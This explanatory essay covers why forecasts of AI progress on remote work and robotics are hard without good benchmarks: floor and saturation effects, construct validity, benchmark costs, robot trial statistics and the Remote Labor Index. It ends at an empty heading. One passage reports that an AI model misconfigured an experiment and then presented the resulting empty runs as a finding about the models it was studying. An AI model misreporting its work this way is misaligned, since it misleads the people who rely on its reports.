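# Forecasting AI performance on remote work and robotics when good benchmarks are missing

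## What forecasters need from a measurement, and what happens without one

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) mostly start from benchmarks. A benchmark consists of a scoring rule and a fixed set of tasks, such as fixing a few hundred software bugs or solving a collection of mathematics problems. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI systems and track them over time. The score is usually a success rate, the share of attempts in which a system completes the task as defined. When the best score has risen steadily for some years, a forecaster can extend the trend to estimate when it will reach a given level.

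Benchmarks have critics even where they are plentiful. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) compares them to standardized tests and presents the view of Moritz Hardt, who has written a book about them, that they are fundamentally broken but fixable. The problem is more basic for long computer projects and physical tasks, where forecasters have few scores to extrapolate from because researchers began measuring AI performance late.

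### How much work is remote, and how much is physical

Remote work here means paid work that a person can do entirely through a computer, from single tasks to projects lasting many days. Robot work means physical tasks that require a machine to turn what it senses into movement, such as carrying, assembling, cleaning and driving. A review of robotics by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, divides these tasks into industrial, household and navigation tasks. Navigation robots already deliver food in several cities and move goods around warehouses. Robots still perform most handling and assembly tasks only in the laboratory.

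A common estimate is that remote work makes up "roughly 35%" of tasks in the US economy, which a 2025 Epoch AI essay qualified with "by some measures". This probably rounds the 34% from Epoch AI's essay on automating remote work. That essay used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to label each task in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, as remote or not based on its description. A small random selection was then checked by hand. The 34% therefore depends on a language model's reading of short written descriptions, and it is a share of tasks, not of hours or wages.

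*How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) gives the best-known alternative estimate, which is higher. It classified whole occupations from survey answers about working conditions, such as how often people use email or work outdoors, and found that 37% of US jobs, accounting for about 46% of wages, could be done entirely from home. By the GPT-4o labels, the five most important tasks are all remote in only 13% of occupations, and the top three are all remote in only 18%. Epoch AI explains the difference by noting that Dingel and Neiman measured what people can manage from home in a pandemic, while the GPT-4o labels are meant to capture what a software agent with control of a computer might take over. The second measure is the relevant one for AI forecasts. The share to use also depends on whether the forecast concerns tasks (about a third are remote) or complete jobs (perhaps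 a sixth).

The amount of physical work is harder to estimate. The remaining 66% of tasks is at best an upper bound, because it includes tasks that must be done in person for reasons other than moving things. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) say only that billions of people do physical work.

Automating either category of work would have an enormous economic effect. In Epoch AI's model, fully automating remote work would double US output even if remote and in-person work substitute poorly for each other, and would multiply it by more than ten if they substitute well. But the calculation starts from the point where AI can already do the work, so forecasters still have to estimate when that will be.

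### What a trend needs

To read a trend, a forecaster needs repeated scores over time from the same tasks under the same scoring rule. The scores also have to fall in a range where systems neither all fail nor all pass. Epoch AI's September 2025 report *AI in 2030* explains that once performance on a task begins to improve as developers scale up computing power, further scaling tends to improve it predictably. The report adds that while models still do no better than random chance, it is hard to say how much more computing power they need before they start to improve.

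Forecasters also need a human baseline, meaning the time, cost and quality that people achieve on the same tasks. Without one, they don't know what score would match human performance. On OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer chores, people succeed about 73% of the time and take a median of roughly 112 seconds, according to Epoch AI. The best systems in 2025 scored a little over 40%, and the score to watch for was 73% rather than 100%. But a baseline can understate what people can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, paid people to attempt software tasks, and they succeeded only about half the time on tasks of about an hour, partly because the pay scheme rewarded quick guesses and giving up early. A motivated professional would presumably do better, so an AI system could match this baseline without matching the professional.

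The last requirement is a known link between the score and the outcome that matters. Researchers call this construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends, among other things, defining the phenomenon, measuring only that, choosing representative tasks, and analysing models' errors. Forecasters also need a more specific estimate, which very few benchmarks provide, of how much real work moves from people to AI when the score reaches 50% or 90%.

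### Four ways to get the forecast wrong

Suppose a new benchmark of accounting projects has only one result, and the best system scores 10%, or one success for every nine failures. If the odds of success double every two years, the score will be 18% in two years. If they double every four months, which is fast but not absurd for AI, it will be 88%. The single score fits both equally well, so the forecast depends entirely on how fast the forecaster assumes the odds will grow. Forecasters often plot the logarithm of these odds, the log-odds, because a rise from 2% to 4% and a rise from 50% to 67% are then about the same distance. Trends in other skills help less than one might hope. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* gives the example of reading comprehension, where scores rose sharply after 2016 and nothing in the curves for other skills would have led an observer to expect it.

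A floor effect is a different problem, because here the scores exist and mislead. Nearly all systems score close to zero, so real differences and real progress do not show. Imagine projects of ten steps, where the client accepts the result only if every step is right. If a system gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the project with probability *p*¹⁰. An improvement from *p* = 0.5 to *p* = 0.7 is large, yet it moves the score from 0.1% to 2.8%. On a benchmark of 50 projects, that is the difference between none accepted and one or two. The next improvement of the same size, to *p* = 0.9, brings the score to 35%. Someone who had drawn a straight line through the first two scores would have predicted about 5.5%. (Real steps are not independent, and systems sometimes catch their own mistakes, so an actual curve will look different in detail.)

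Something similar happened with the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark built from real freelance projects. Its main score is the automation rate, the share of projects on which human judges rate the AI's result at least as good as the paid professional's. At its launch in October 2025 the best system managed 2.5%, as Jones reported in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (2025). By mid-2026 the figure had "barely moved" and was still under 5%, according to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. HCAMag's number was correct, but a flat score near zero is weak evidence that ability was standing still. The later jump does not prove that ability had been growing smoothly, either.

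At the other end of the scale, a benchmark saturates when the best systems score too close to the maximum for it to tell them apart. Suppose a test has 100 one-hour tasks, three of which have faulty answer keys, so the highest honest score is 97. A system scores 95 in January and its successor scores 96 in June. Over the same months, the longest project the systems can finish grows from two hours to eight, and the job being forecast takes forty. A forecaster needs both the eight-hour and forty-hour figures but can't get either from the test scores, and the one-point gain makes progress look as if it has slowed.

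Benchmarks now saturate quickly. In Epoch AI's podcast discussion *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, one speaker says that some benchmarks came near saturation within one or two years, even though their makers tried hard to make them last, and that building such benchmarks now costs millions of dollars. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* argues that nobody can predict the scores of much later systems on tests hard enough to challenge them, because nobody has written those tests yet. METR responded by putting different tests on one scale, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The scale helped for a while, but by August 2026, Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* described METR's measurement as saturated too.

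Finally, a benchmark can have a long record, a good range and a human baseline, and still measure something easier than the job. For example, a bookkeeper's ten-hour assignment might consist of four hours of clearly specified data entry and six hours of chasing missing receipts and deciding what to do about odd ones. If a benchmark covers only the data entry and the best score rises from 50% to 95%, the AI can do 3.8 of the ten hours, or 38% of the work, but it can't complete any assignment from start to finish. The figure of 95% would be far too high as an estimate of how much of the job is automated, and the trend in scores doesn't show when AI will be able to do the other six hours.

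The gap often arises because benchmark tasks are "clean and contained" while the world is messy, as the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra puts it in 80,000 Hours' *Beyond benchmarks*. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) made the most careful recent attempt to measure the gap in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They gave six AI models 11 tasks from their own workplace, including graphic design and research planning, and graded the output as they would a colleague's. The two leading models met 65% of the rubric items on average, but the work on every task would have been sent back for revision or rejected if a human had submitted it. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, ran a pilot experiment with too small an output limit for the models it was studying, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a finding about the models. Eleven tasks at one research organisation is a narrow sample, and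 the study had dropped a basic charting task because AI already did it acceptably most of the time. Hong (2026) included newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and again found that none of the six models tested met the employee standard, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's general index of AI capability.

A poorly chosen measure can greatly mislead forecasters. Epoch AI notes that if researchers in the early 1990s had used chess to estimate time horizons, they would have concluded that computers of the time could handle tasks of hours or even days.

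### The choice of fields in *AI in 2030*

Epoch AI's 2025 report, which Google DeepMind commissioned, is an example of careful forecasting under these constraints. It extends trends in computing power, investment, data and energy to 2030, then forecasts what AI will be able to do in software engineering, mathematics, molecular biology and weather prediction. It has no chapter on robotics or on remote work in general.

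Missing benchmarks only partly explain why *AI in 2030* focuses on scientific research and development. The first reason it gives is that AI's effect on the world is too broad a question, so it narrows the question to a field that several AI developers have named as a goal and that raises productivity elsewhere. It says that broad automation across the economy may have larger effects in the short and medium term. Measurement also limited the choice, since the conclusion says that the report looked at areas with relatively compelling evidence, meaning tasks with relevant benchmarks on which AI is already making progress.

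The report does cover remote work in two places. It uses the 34% figure to estimate that doubling output in a tenth of remote tasks would raise GDP by 1–2%, but this estimates the value of automation, not when AI will be capable of it. The software chapter also uses SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance coding jobs priced at hundreds to thousands of dollars, which are certainly remote work. The report says that arguably no benchmark thoroughly covers substantial open-ended software projects, such as building a new database from general requirements. Robotics comes up in the capability chapters only as part of laboratory biology, among the areas the report sets aside as less clearly within AI's reach or harder to analyse. For physical work, the report gives no trend curve, only a forecast that by 2030 anything physical in research will probably have advanced proportionally less than anything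 digital.

This method predicts dates for tasks that have benchmark scores, but is much less informative about tasks that don't. The report projected that SWE-bench, a set of well-defined software issues, would be solved in 2026, and RE-Bench, a set of harder research-engineering problems, in 2027. Its example of a task without visible progress was autonomously proving a substantial new mathematical theorem. The report described this as plausible before 2030 but could not predict a date. AI systems were doing it by autumn 2026. The lack of a trend was a reason to be very uncertain about whether the result would come early or late, and a reader who took it to mean the result was far off would have been wrong.

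The filter may also bias forecasts in the other direction. *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that when people can easily check an answer, developers can also more easily turn that check into a training signal. AI therefore improves faster in fields that are easy to measure. Trends from software and mathematics are likely to overstate, on average, the rate of progress on work that is hard to check, though nobody has a good estimate of by how much.

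### How the complaint stands in December 2026

Benchmarks now exist for both remote work and robotics, although until well into 2025 it was fair to say that much of both fields had none. Tests of professional work have multiplied and include GDPval, Agents' Last Exam and GDPx. Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen from the bottom of its range to the middle, and general language models have begun to top some robot benchmarks.

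Forecasters now lack agreed, high-quality measurements. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues against choosing fields by their share of GDP or from the O*NET list, because the strongest models will matter most in a few valuable domains. Its 206 tasks therefore cover fields such as chip design, finance and cybersecurity, and leave out government and real estate. This selection is sensible for tracking the best models but poor for estimating what share of jobs AI can do. A forecaster who uses a trend from one question to answer the other repeats the bookkeeping error above.

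Benchmark quality is also uneven. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that in a batch of reviews published in October 2026, Epoch AI graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and had too little information to decide on four more. The batch is small and covers benchmarks of all kinds, but it fits Lambert's complaint in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (2026) that developers have a much clearer recipe for raising scores than anyone has for building meaningful tests at the frontier. In August 2026, Epoch AI judged that most benchmarking had still dealt with fairly narrow tasks, and named the Remote Labor Index as one of the exceptions. For physical industries, it suggested measuring whether AI can talk a less-skilled technician through the repair of a broken machine on a factory floor, which is more modest than a robot test.

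## Why benchmarks of long projects and robot work are costly to build

A program can mark an exam question almost for free, but people have to grade a two-week design project or reset the towels after a robot fails to fold them. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes most earlier reasoning tests as text only, short, easy to grade, and solvable by human experts but not by AI. Models have now saturated many of these tests, and the essay advises benchmark makers to give up at least one of the four conditions, which takes more time and money. A benchmark of real remote projects gives up three, because the work is long, hard to grade and full of images, video and spreadsheets.

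### From a paid project to a benchmark task

Benchmark makers first need real projects, but a finished project usually belongs to the client who paid for it. Freelance platforms are the easiest source, because each job comes with a written brief, a price and a result that the client accepted. The Remote Labor Index drew on one of them, Upwork, according to Epoch AI. Freelance jobs are a less realistic sample of remote work, however, because clients send out work that they can describe in a brief and hand to a stranger. The sample therefore contains little of the work that depends on an employee's knowledge of the firm.

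The benchmark's makers then have to remove whatever the client would not want others to see, which takes more than deleting names. In a financial model for a chain of dental clinics, for example, the addresses, rents and salaries could each identify the firm. Anyone who changes them must also change every total, chart and paragraph that depends on them, or the AI will meet contradictions that the human professional never had. This has to be done by somebody who understands the work, at professional rates. It can be cheaper to pay professionals to invent a client and write its files, but invented files tend to be too clean, with little in them beyond what the task requires. Part of a real accountant's job is to notice problems in the files, such as two versions of the same lease.

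Most of the projects also have to stay secret, since a developer who trains a model on them can raise its score without making it better at the work in general. Secrecy gives only partial protection. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, points out that a developer may have bought training tasks that happen to look a lot like a hidden benchmark.

A human baseline, the time professionals need for the same work, is another expense. Freelance records show prices, but a fixed price is a poor measure of hours, so a careful benchmark maker pays professionals to do the work again and times them. At $50 an hour, one attempt at each of 100 thirty-hour projects costs $150,000, and measuring how much professionals differ would take more attempts. Some makers guess instead. In MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, an AI has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source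 code. Tom Adamczewski, who developed most of it, thinks that one task, based on a program of about 16,000 lines, would take an experienced engineer several weeks without AI help. He calls this estimate extremely speculative, and a forecaster who puts the task on a time-horizon chart would be relying on it.

The AI also needs the files and software that the professional had. *Evaluating agents on the Hub* (Rogge, 2026) describes the current practice, in which each task is a container, a sealed software environment that holds a whole project and sometimes several running applications. A program around the model runs it through tens or hundreds of actions, and grading may need a second container and an AI judge. Free software is easy to include, but an architect's or film editor's software may need a paid licence for every parallel copy and a model that can work through menus and windows. Benchmark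 makers can pay for this, substitute a free program or choose tasks that end in a plain document. If the substitute is a worse tool, the model may score below its real ability, a problem researchers call under-elicitation.

Grading is often the largest recurring cost. When a program can't check the result, another AI model or a person has to judge it. APEX-Agents, a benchmark of law, consulting and banking tasks, gives an AI judge a detailed rubric, with points for details like naming the contract clause that a data breach violated. An expert has to write each rubric and anticipate what a good answer would contain, and an unusual but better answer may earn no points. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index use human graders. If three people each spend an hour on each of 100 projects, grading every new model takes 300 hours. Adamczewski notes that grading this way would have been ludicrous when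 benchmarks had a thousand items, but smaller benchmarks have made it conceivable.

Human grading also gets harder as AI improves. The Remote Labor Index has graders judge whether the result would probably have satisfied the client. Burnham thought a quick judgment was adequate while failures were obvious, such as a shapeless blob instead of a Superman logo, but he expected finer distinctions to be harder. The best score is now above 40%, so more results are presumably close to the boundary between satisfactory and unsatisfactory.

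Benchmark builders can save money by using existing judges. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the students' work. Epoch AI suggests trying the same with law reviews, research conferences and short-story contests. However, these institutions judge prestigious work, and jobs such as bookkeeping have no equivalent contests.

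### Clients, company knowledge and months of work

These costs lead benchmark makers to favor tasks that come with all the necessary files and require a single result. Burnham describes GDPval's tasks as very self-contained because, apart from web search, the model receives the documents it needs and usually returns one document.

Conversation with a client is difficult to include in a benchmark because different systems ask different questions. One AI might ask about the budget and learn that it has halved, while another doesn't ask and designs for the old figure. This tests an important skill fairly only if the client gives the same answers to every model for as long as the benchmark runs. Human clients are expensive and inconsistent. Using an AI as the client costs less, but the score then depends partly on which model plays that role, and replacing the model means new scores can't be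 compared with the earlier ones that forecasters want to extrapolate from.

Company knowledge is even harder to reproduce in a benchmark. It is spread across old emails, meetings and colleagues' memories, and firms are less willing to release the written part than most other material. A benchmark maker could invent a company with five years of correspondence, but would have to keep thousands of messages consistent.

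Month-long projects make every other part of a benchmark more expensive. A baseline for 100 projects of 160 hours each costs $800,000 at the same $50 an hour, still with one attempt per project. Collecting it takes a month even if all the professionals start on the same day. Clients also often change the goal halfway through real projects of this length.

These omissions affect what a high score predicts. Florian Brand, who worked on Epoch AI's review of three such benchmarks, compares their tasks to fixing bugs or adding small features. AI systems that became good at those changed how software engineers spend their day, but did not replace the profession. Rising scores on self-contained tasks are similarly evidence that people will delegate more pieces of their work.

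### Testing on real robots

A robot policy is the program or model that turns what a robot senses into movements. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?*, an essay in the newsletter *It Can Think!*, explains that small errors in movement add up and that a good policy corrects them as it goes. Testers therefore have to run the policy on a real robot or in a simulation, rather than grade it against a file of correct answers.

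Real robots differ from one laboratory to the next. The essay lists differences in joint positions, sensor placement, motor types, heat build-up and backlash (the play between gear teeth), which it says often matter more than the algorithm. *RoboArena* (2025), which spreads its tests over many sites, also lists lighting, scene layout and manufacturing differences between robots as hard to match.

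Conditions also change within a single laboratory. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, had two robot arms fold T-shirts, and one policy succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts. After reorganising the lab, they repeated the test with the same policy and starting positions, and the policy failed all eight times. Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, reports a similar effect in a benchmark where a robot arm moves spoons, towels, scissors and batteries between bins. One policy's completion rate differed by 22 percentage points depending on whether the camera and the bin were on the same side or opposite sides, which is more than the gap between the two leading policies. The difference between a 2024 score from one laboratory and a 2026 score from another may therefore reflect how the equipment and rooms were arranged rather than progress in robotics.

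After every attempt, somebody has to reset the scene by unfolding the shirt or returning the batteries to their bin. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) say in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* that evaluators can run only about 10 to 60 trials per setting because of this labour and because large models are slow to compute movements. Somebody also has to stand by to stop the robot. In Arkhangelskiy's tests, the operator stopped it for safety in about 4% of episodes with the two leading policies and 19% with the weakest. Over a long series of trials, the motors heat up, the gears loosen and the grippers wear, so the robot's condition changes slightly between the first trial and the last, and a breakage can end the series.

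Trials are slow because the robots work slowly. Arkhangelskiy tested four vision-language-action models, which produce robot movements directly from camera images and a written instruction. The best took about seven times as long per item as a person steering the same arm by remote control. None of the four could do the task without extra training, so the benchmark also needed 449 recorded demonstrations, about 13 hours in total.

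Even deciding whether a robot succeeded can be difficult. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* describes a robot that poured ice into a sink, hesitated, put the cup down and tipped it over. Two of the three co-authors who watched thought the robot had failed, and the third thought it had succeeded. The paper recommends that one person write detailed criteria in advance and a different person apply them.

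### What simulation saves and what it loses

Simulation avoids most of these problems. The scene resets at once, many copies run in parallel and nothing breaks. The main difficulty is simulating the physics of contact. Six numbers fix the position and orientation of a solid block, and its path through the air is easy to compute. But when a gripper closes on the block, forces change within milliseconds and depend on stiffness, friction and small details of the two surfaces. A simulator approximates these forces, and a slightly wrong friction value can decide whether the block slips. As *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* points out, a researcher who wants a real robot to stack blocks can just buy some, but in a simulator they have to set the blocks' masses and friction and make sure that contact works.

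Cloth is harder to simulate than a rigid object because it has no fixed shape. The simulator has to track many linked points, any of which can touch the table, the gripper or another part of the cloth. Pouring a liquid requires tracking many particles or small volumes that split, merge and splash. Adding detail makes a simulation more accurate but slower, so a faithful simulation of laundry or cooking saves less money compared with physical tests.

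Yang, Eppner and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, cite performance drops of up to 24–30% when policies move from simulation to reality. They work at NVIDIA and propose to address this with more realistic simulation, using an NVIDIA simulator. If every policy dropped by the same amount, a forecaster could subtract it, so the size of the drop matters less than whether policies that score higher in simulation also score higher on real robots, and by how much.

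The robot maker X Square Robot tried to build a simulation whose scores predict real-world performance. It adjusted its simulated arms until they followed the real ones to within millimetres, and its *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) gives a correlation of 0.84 between simulated and real scores. A linear fit to the simulated scores would therefore account for about 71% (0.84 squared) of the variation in the real scores. That is enough to separate strong policies from weak ones, but not to tell whether a policy with a high simulated score will succeed 80% or 90% of the time in a warehouse.

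The correlation between simulated and real results can also weaken once developers optimise for the simulator. X Square Robot warns that a policy can memorise scenes, and NVIDIA observes that most benchmarks take their training and test images from the same visual source. When X Square Robot tested policies under conditions outside its training data, the best policy's success rate fell from 53.9% to 34.3%. Somebody therefore has to keep checking the simulator against real robots, particularly for new kinds of task. *RoboChallenge* (2025) describes a widespread belief that tests on real machines are mandatory, because reality always contains factors that a digital copy leaves out.

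### How many trials a claim needs

Slow trials are a bigger problem because a few of them are not enough. Arkhangelskiy looked at 13 recent robotics papers and found typically 10 to 20 trials per condition and no reported confidence intervals.

If a robot succeeds in 10 of 20 trials, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from 30% to 70%. This is the Wilson interval, a standard method that includes every true rate *p* for which the observed 50% lies within 1.96 standard errors of *p*. The standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *n* is the number of trials. For *p* = 30%, it is √(0.3 × 0.7/20), or 10.2 percentage points, and 1.96 times that is 20 points, the distance from 30% to 50%. The same holds for 70%. A more conservative exact calculation gives 27% to 73%. Narrowing the Wilson interval to five points on either side takes about 380 trials.

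The same formula applies to remote work. If a benchmark uses 100 projects to represent a whole market, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about ten points on either side.

Comparing two similar systems is much more expensive. *How do you know if you're making progress?*, a blog post about PhAIL, likens a gap between 47% and 53% over 20 tries to winning a coin flip. (With 20 tries the score moves in steps of five points, so neither figure could even occur.) If these are the true rates and each system gets 20 trials, the worse one will come out ahead about 30% of the time and tie about 12% of the time. The usual formula for the number of trials per system is

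*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of seeing a difference between equal systems (the significance level), and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power). With 0.47 and 0.53, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.498/0.0036, or about 1,090 trials for each system. At five minutes per trial, including the reset, testing both systems takes about 180 hours.

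Testing two systems from the same starting positions can reduce the number of trials needed to compare them. Arkhangelskiy calculates that detecting a five-point difference this way takes 600 to 1,500 pairs of trials. The reduction is largest when the two systems mostly succeed and fail in the same situations, because then few pairs differ by chance.

Showing that a robot is reliable also takes many trials. A machine that repeats an operation a thousand times per shift and fails 1% of the time will fail about ten times per shift, so a factory may need evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. A robot that fails exactly 1% of the time has a probability of 0.99*ⁿ* of completing *n* trials without a failure. That probability falls to 5% when *n* = ln 0.05/ln 0.99 = 298.1, so the tester needs 299 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. At half an hour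 per trial, this takes about 150 hours. A single failure raises the requirement to 473 trials, or nearly 240 hours. Even a robot that fails only once in 200 attempts on average has just a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure.

Testing doesn't get easier as robots improve, because failures become rarer and each trial gives less information about them. According to Paxton (2026), Jason Ma of the robotics company Dyna told a recent workshop that "evaluation is the bottleneck" because a good signal takes so long to get once models do fairly well.

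### Attempts to make real trials cheaper

Several projects let developers test policies on robots that somebody else maintains. *RoboChallenge* puts a fleet of machines online, and developers control them over the internet without handing over their models. The largest plan is RoboColosseum, a collaboration with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. O’Shei (2026), in *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs*, lists more than 100 robots in 140 environments, 10,000 planned hours of testing and public records of every attempt, including failures. (The similarly named RoboColiseum is a simulation platform, which the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) covered in October 2026.)

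RoboColosseum's ten thousand hours are a lot by the standards of the field, but spread evenly over 140 environments they come to about 71 hours each. At five minutes per trial, that allows about 860 trials per environment, shared among all policies. Distinguishing 47% from 53% in one environment takes about 2,200 trials. RoboColosseum could show how well policies cope with variety, and the public failures may be useful for training, but it will not show which of two closely matched policies is better in each environment.

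Shared robots also limit which tasks can be tested. Fast movements are difficult if the policy runs on a distant computer, because of the delay, and automatic resets limit the choice further. armnet, a small public test cell, needs neither resets nor human judges because its two-armed robot presses buttons that spring back and register the press. It runs 20 trials per policy, so its results have the same 40-point interval as the example above. Some of RoboArena's volunteer teams did not finish the evaluations they had taken on, according to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, and the RoboArena leaderboard now marks models with few trials.

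Better statistical methods can reduce the number of trials needed. In a conventional test, the evaluator fixes the number of trials in advance and looks at the result once. Adding trials after an unclear result and testing again raises the risk of a false finding. A 2025 paper by Snyder, Hancock and colleagues introduced STEP, a rule that lets the evaluator check after every trial and stop early while keeping that risk at the chosen level. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier rules of this kind.

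*Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to partial credit. Its method, N-SCORE, works like a running bet that the new policy is better. The evidence starts at 1. After each pair of trials, the evaluator multiplies it by 1 + ξ(*r*₁ − *r*₀), where *r*₁ and *r*₀ are the shares of the task that the new and old policies completed and ξ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1. If the new policy is no better, the evidence doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore stop at 20 and claim an improvement at the 5% level. If the new policy always completed 90% of the task, the old one 40%, and the bet stayed at 0.5, each pair would multiply the evidence by 1.25 and the test would end after 14 pairs. On real and simulated data, the method needed up to 70% fewer trials than fixed batches. The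 savings are smaller when the policies are close, which is when a comparison needs the most trials.

Partial credit can hide the result a customer cares about. In a pancake test by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, one policy picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake in all 23 attempts, but got it onto the plate in only four. Stopping a test as soon as one policy is clearly ahead shows which policy is better, but tends to overstate the lead. This is a particular problem for forecasters, who want to know how good each policy is.

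Arkhangelskiy gets more information from each trial by recording how long every item takes and comparing the whole distribution of times. This distinguished two of three close pairs of policies with 25 to 30 trials per type of object, where success rates could not. But a difference between distributions doesn't show which policy is better. In the same data, one policy had the highest success rate within 30 seconds, another had the highest average speed relative to a human, and a third beat the human's time most often. A developer who chooses the measure after seeing the results can therefore often choose which policy ranks first.

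### Whether benchmark building can keep pace

The high price is harder to justify because benchmarks are useful only briefly. Makers choose tasks that current systems mostly fail, then spend months collecting, cleaning and timing them while the systems improve. Suppose the best system would score 5% on the day work begins, and its odds of success double every three months. It will reach 90% after about 22 months. If the benchmark takes nine months to build, the score is already about 30% on release, and forecasters get about 13 months of useful data before it reaches 90%.

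Adamczewski intended MirrorCode to be very hard, yet models had mastered many of its early tasks before its release. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, stayed useful for about two years. Burnham considers that a success and credits its makers for paying experts to check each other's questions. Robot benchmarks may now be saturating as quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five of them and reports the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% over a year, then to 43% in the next three months. Playground has an interest in the subject because it runs its own index and offers evaluations to developers, but the change is large.

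The host of Epoch AI's podcast put the pessimists' case to Burnham and Adamczewski. A benchmark that costs millions and saturates within two years may provide too little information to justify its price. Even with unlimited money, AI may catch up during the six months it takes to build one. A benchmark that doesn't saturate quickly may still not measure what people care about, a worry Lambert shares.

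Adamczewski replies that measurement becomes more valuable as it becomes more expensive, because knowing what AI can do matters more as AI gets more powerful. He argues that if every other benchmark were saturated, a team with an unsaturated one would have something extremely valuable. Burnham suggests comparing benchmark budgets with AI companies' revenue, which makes a few million dollars look small. Both build benchmarks for a living, though this doesn't make their arguments wrong. Who should pay is a harder question, because the companies with the revenue also have the most at stake in the scores.

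To build benchmarks faster, Burnham recommends starting small. A maker can spend half a day trying to get a current model to do the task, publish a few hard examples, and move on if models solve them quickly. Adamczewski adds that a team can do much of the work in parallel and that AI helps to build the tests. He guesses that AI doubles his own speed but notes that people are bad at estimating this. These methods work best for software tasks such as his. Hiring more professionals doesn't shorten a month-long project, and AI help with programming doesn't save time for a person who has to refold a towel 1,000 times.

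Burnham and Adamczewski differ somewhat on whether benchmarks capture what matters. Burnham thinks people expect too much of them. In his view, a high score shows that a system can do tasks like those in the benchmark, and benchmark makers should choose tasks that somebody wants done. Adamczewski largely agrees but has more reservations. In 2020, he would have expected a model that scored 50% on questions like GPQA's to have much larger economic effects than actually followed, and he suspects that something about long, messy work makes it hard to turn into a test.

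Burnham also argues that a benchmark is useful even if models saturate it on the day of release, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a definite fact. This is a good reason to build more benchmarks, but one that is saturated at release is less useful to forecasters, who need a trend. Running older models on the new tasks can recover part of that trend, if those models are still available and somebody pays for the extra grading or robot time.

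## Remote-work benchmarks and how current systems score

In February 2026, the best AI scores on three benchmarks of remote work were 74% on GDPval, 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compared the three for Epoch AI. The scores differ so much because the benchmarks use different kinds of tasks, of different lengths, and have different standards for passing them. Only the Remote Labor Index consists mainly of projects that clients had paid for. It also has the longest projects, which take a human 29 hours on average, against seven for GDPval and two for APEX-Agents. Its best score has risen about tenfold since February 2026.

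### The projects in the Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, built the Remote Labor Index. The team advertised on Upwork for freelancers in each eligible category of work and bought samples of jobs they had already done (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). Each sample included the brief, the client's files and the finished work, and cost $41 on average. The 358 freelancers had worked an average of 2,341 hours on the platform. They supplied 550 projects, but the team rejected most of these during checking and cleaning. Roughly one project in six came from other sources, mainly work that the team found online and got permission to use. The final set has 240 projects, 230 of them secret.

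The professionals took an average of 28.9 hours per project and charged an average of $633, or about $22 an hour. A few very large jobs raise both averages. The longest took 450 hours, and the most expensive cost $22,500. The medians are 11.5 hours and $200, so half of the projects took about a day and a half of work or less. The freelancers reported their own hours, which are missing for 16% of projects. Brand and Burnham find the reported hours fairly believable because they correlate closely with the prices, but freelancers who had forgotten their hours might well have estimated them from the price.

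The rule that most shaped the selection was that a judge must be able to open the result in a web browser and assess it on the spot. This favours work that people can see or hear, such as video, 3D models, graphic design, architecture and audio. It excludes back-end programming and desktop software, as well as search-engine optimisation, whose effects take time to appear. Other rules excluded work that requires contact with the client, a team or a live system, and privacy concerns ruled out most legal work. The makers also dropped content writing and related categories, because AI could already do many of those projects and they would have added little information.

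Leaving out much of writing and programming, which are among the things AI does best, probably makes the automation rate lower than it would be for freelance work as a whole, while leaving out client contact and teamwork probably makes it higher. Mazeika and colleagues argue that the index resembles the real market more closely than earlier benchmarks do, but their comparison of work types counts each of Upwork's 64 categories once, regardless of how many jobs it contains, and they note that actual jobs lean more towards software. An automation rate of 41% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of Upwork jobs that AI can do, and a worse one for remote work in general.

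### One project from brief to verdict

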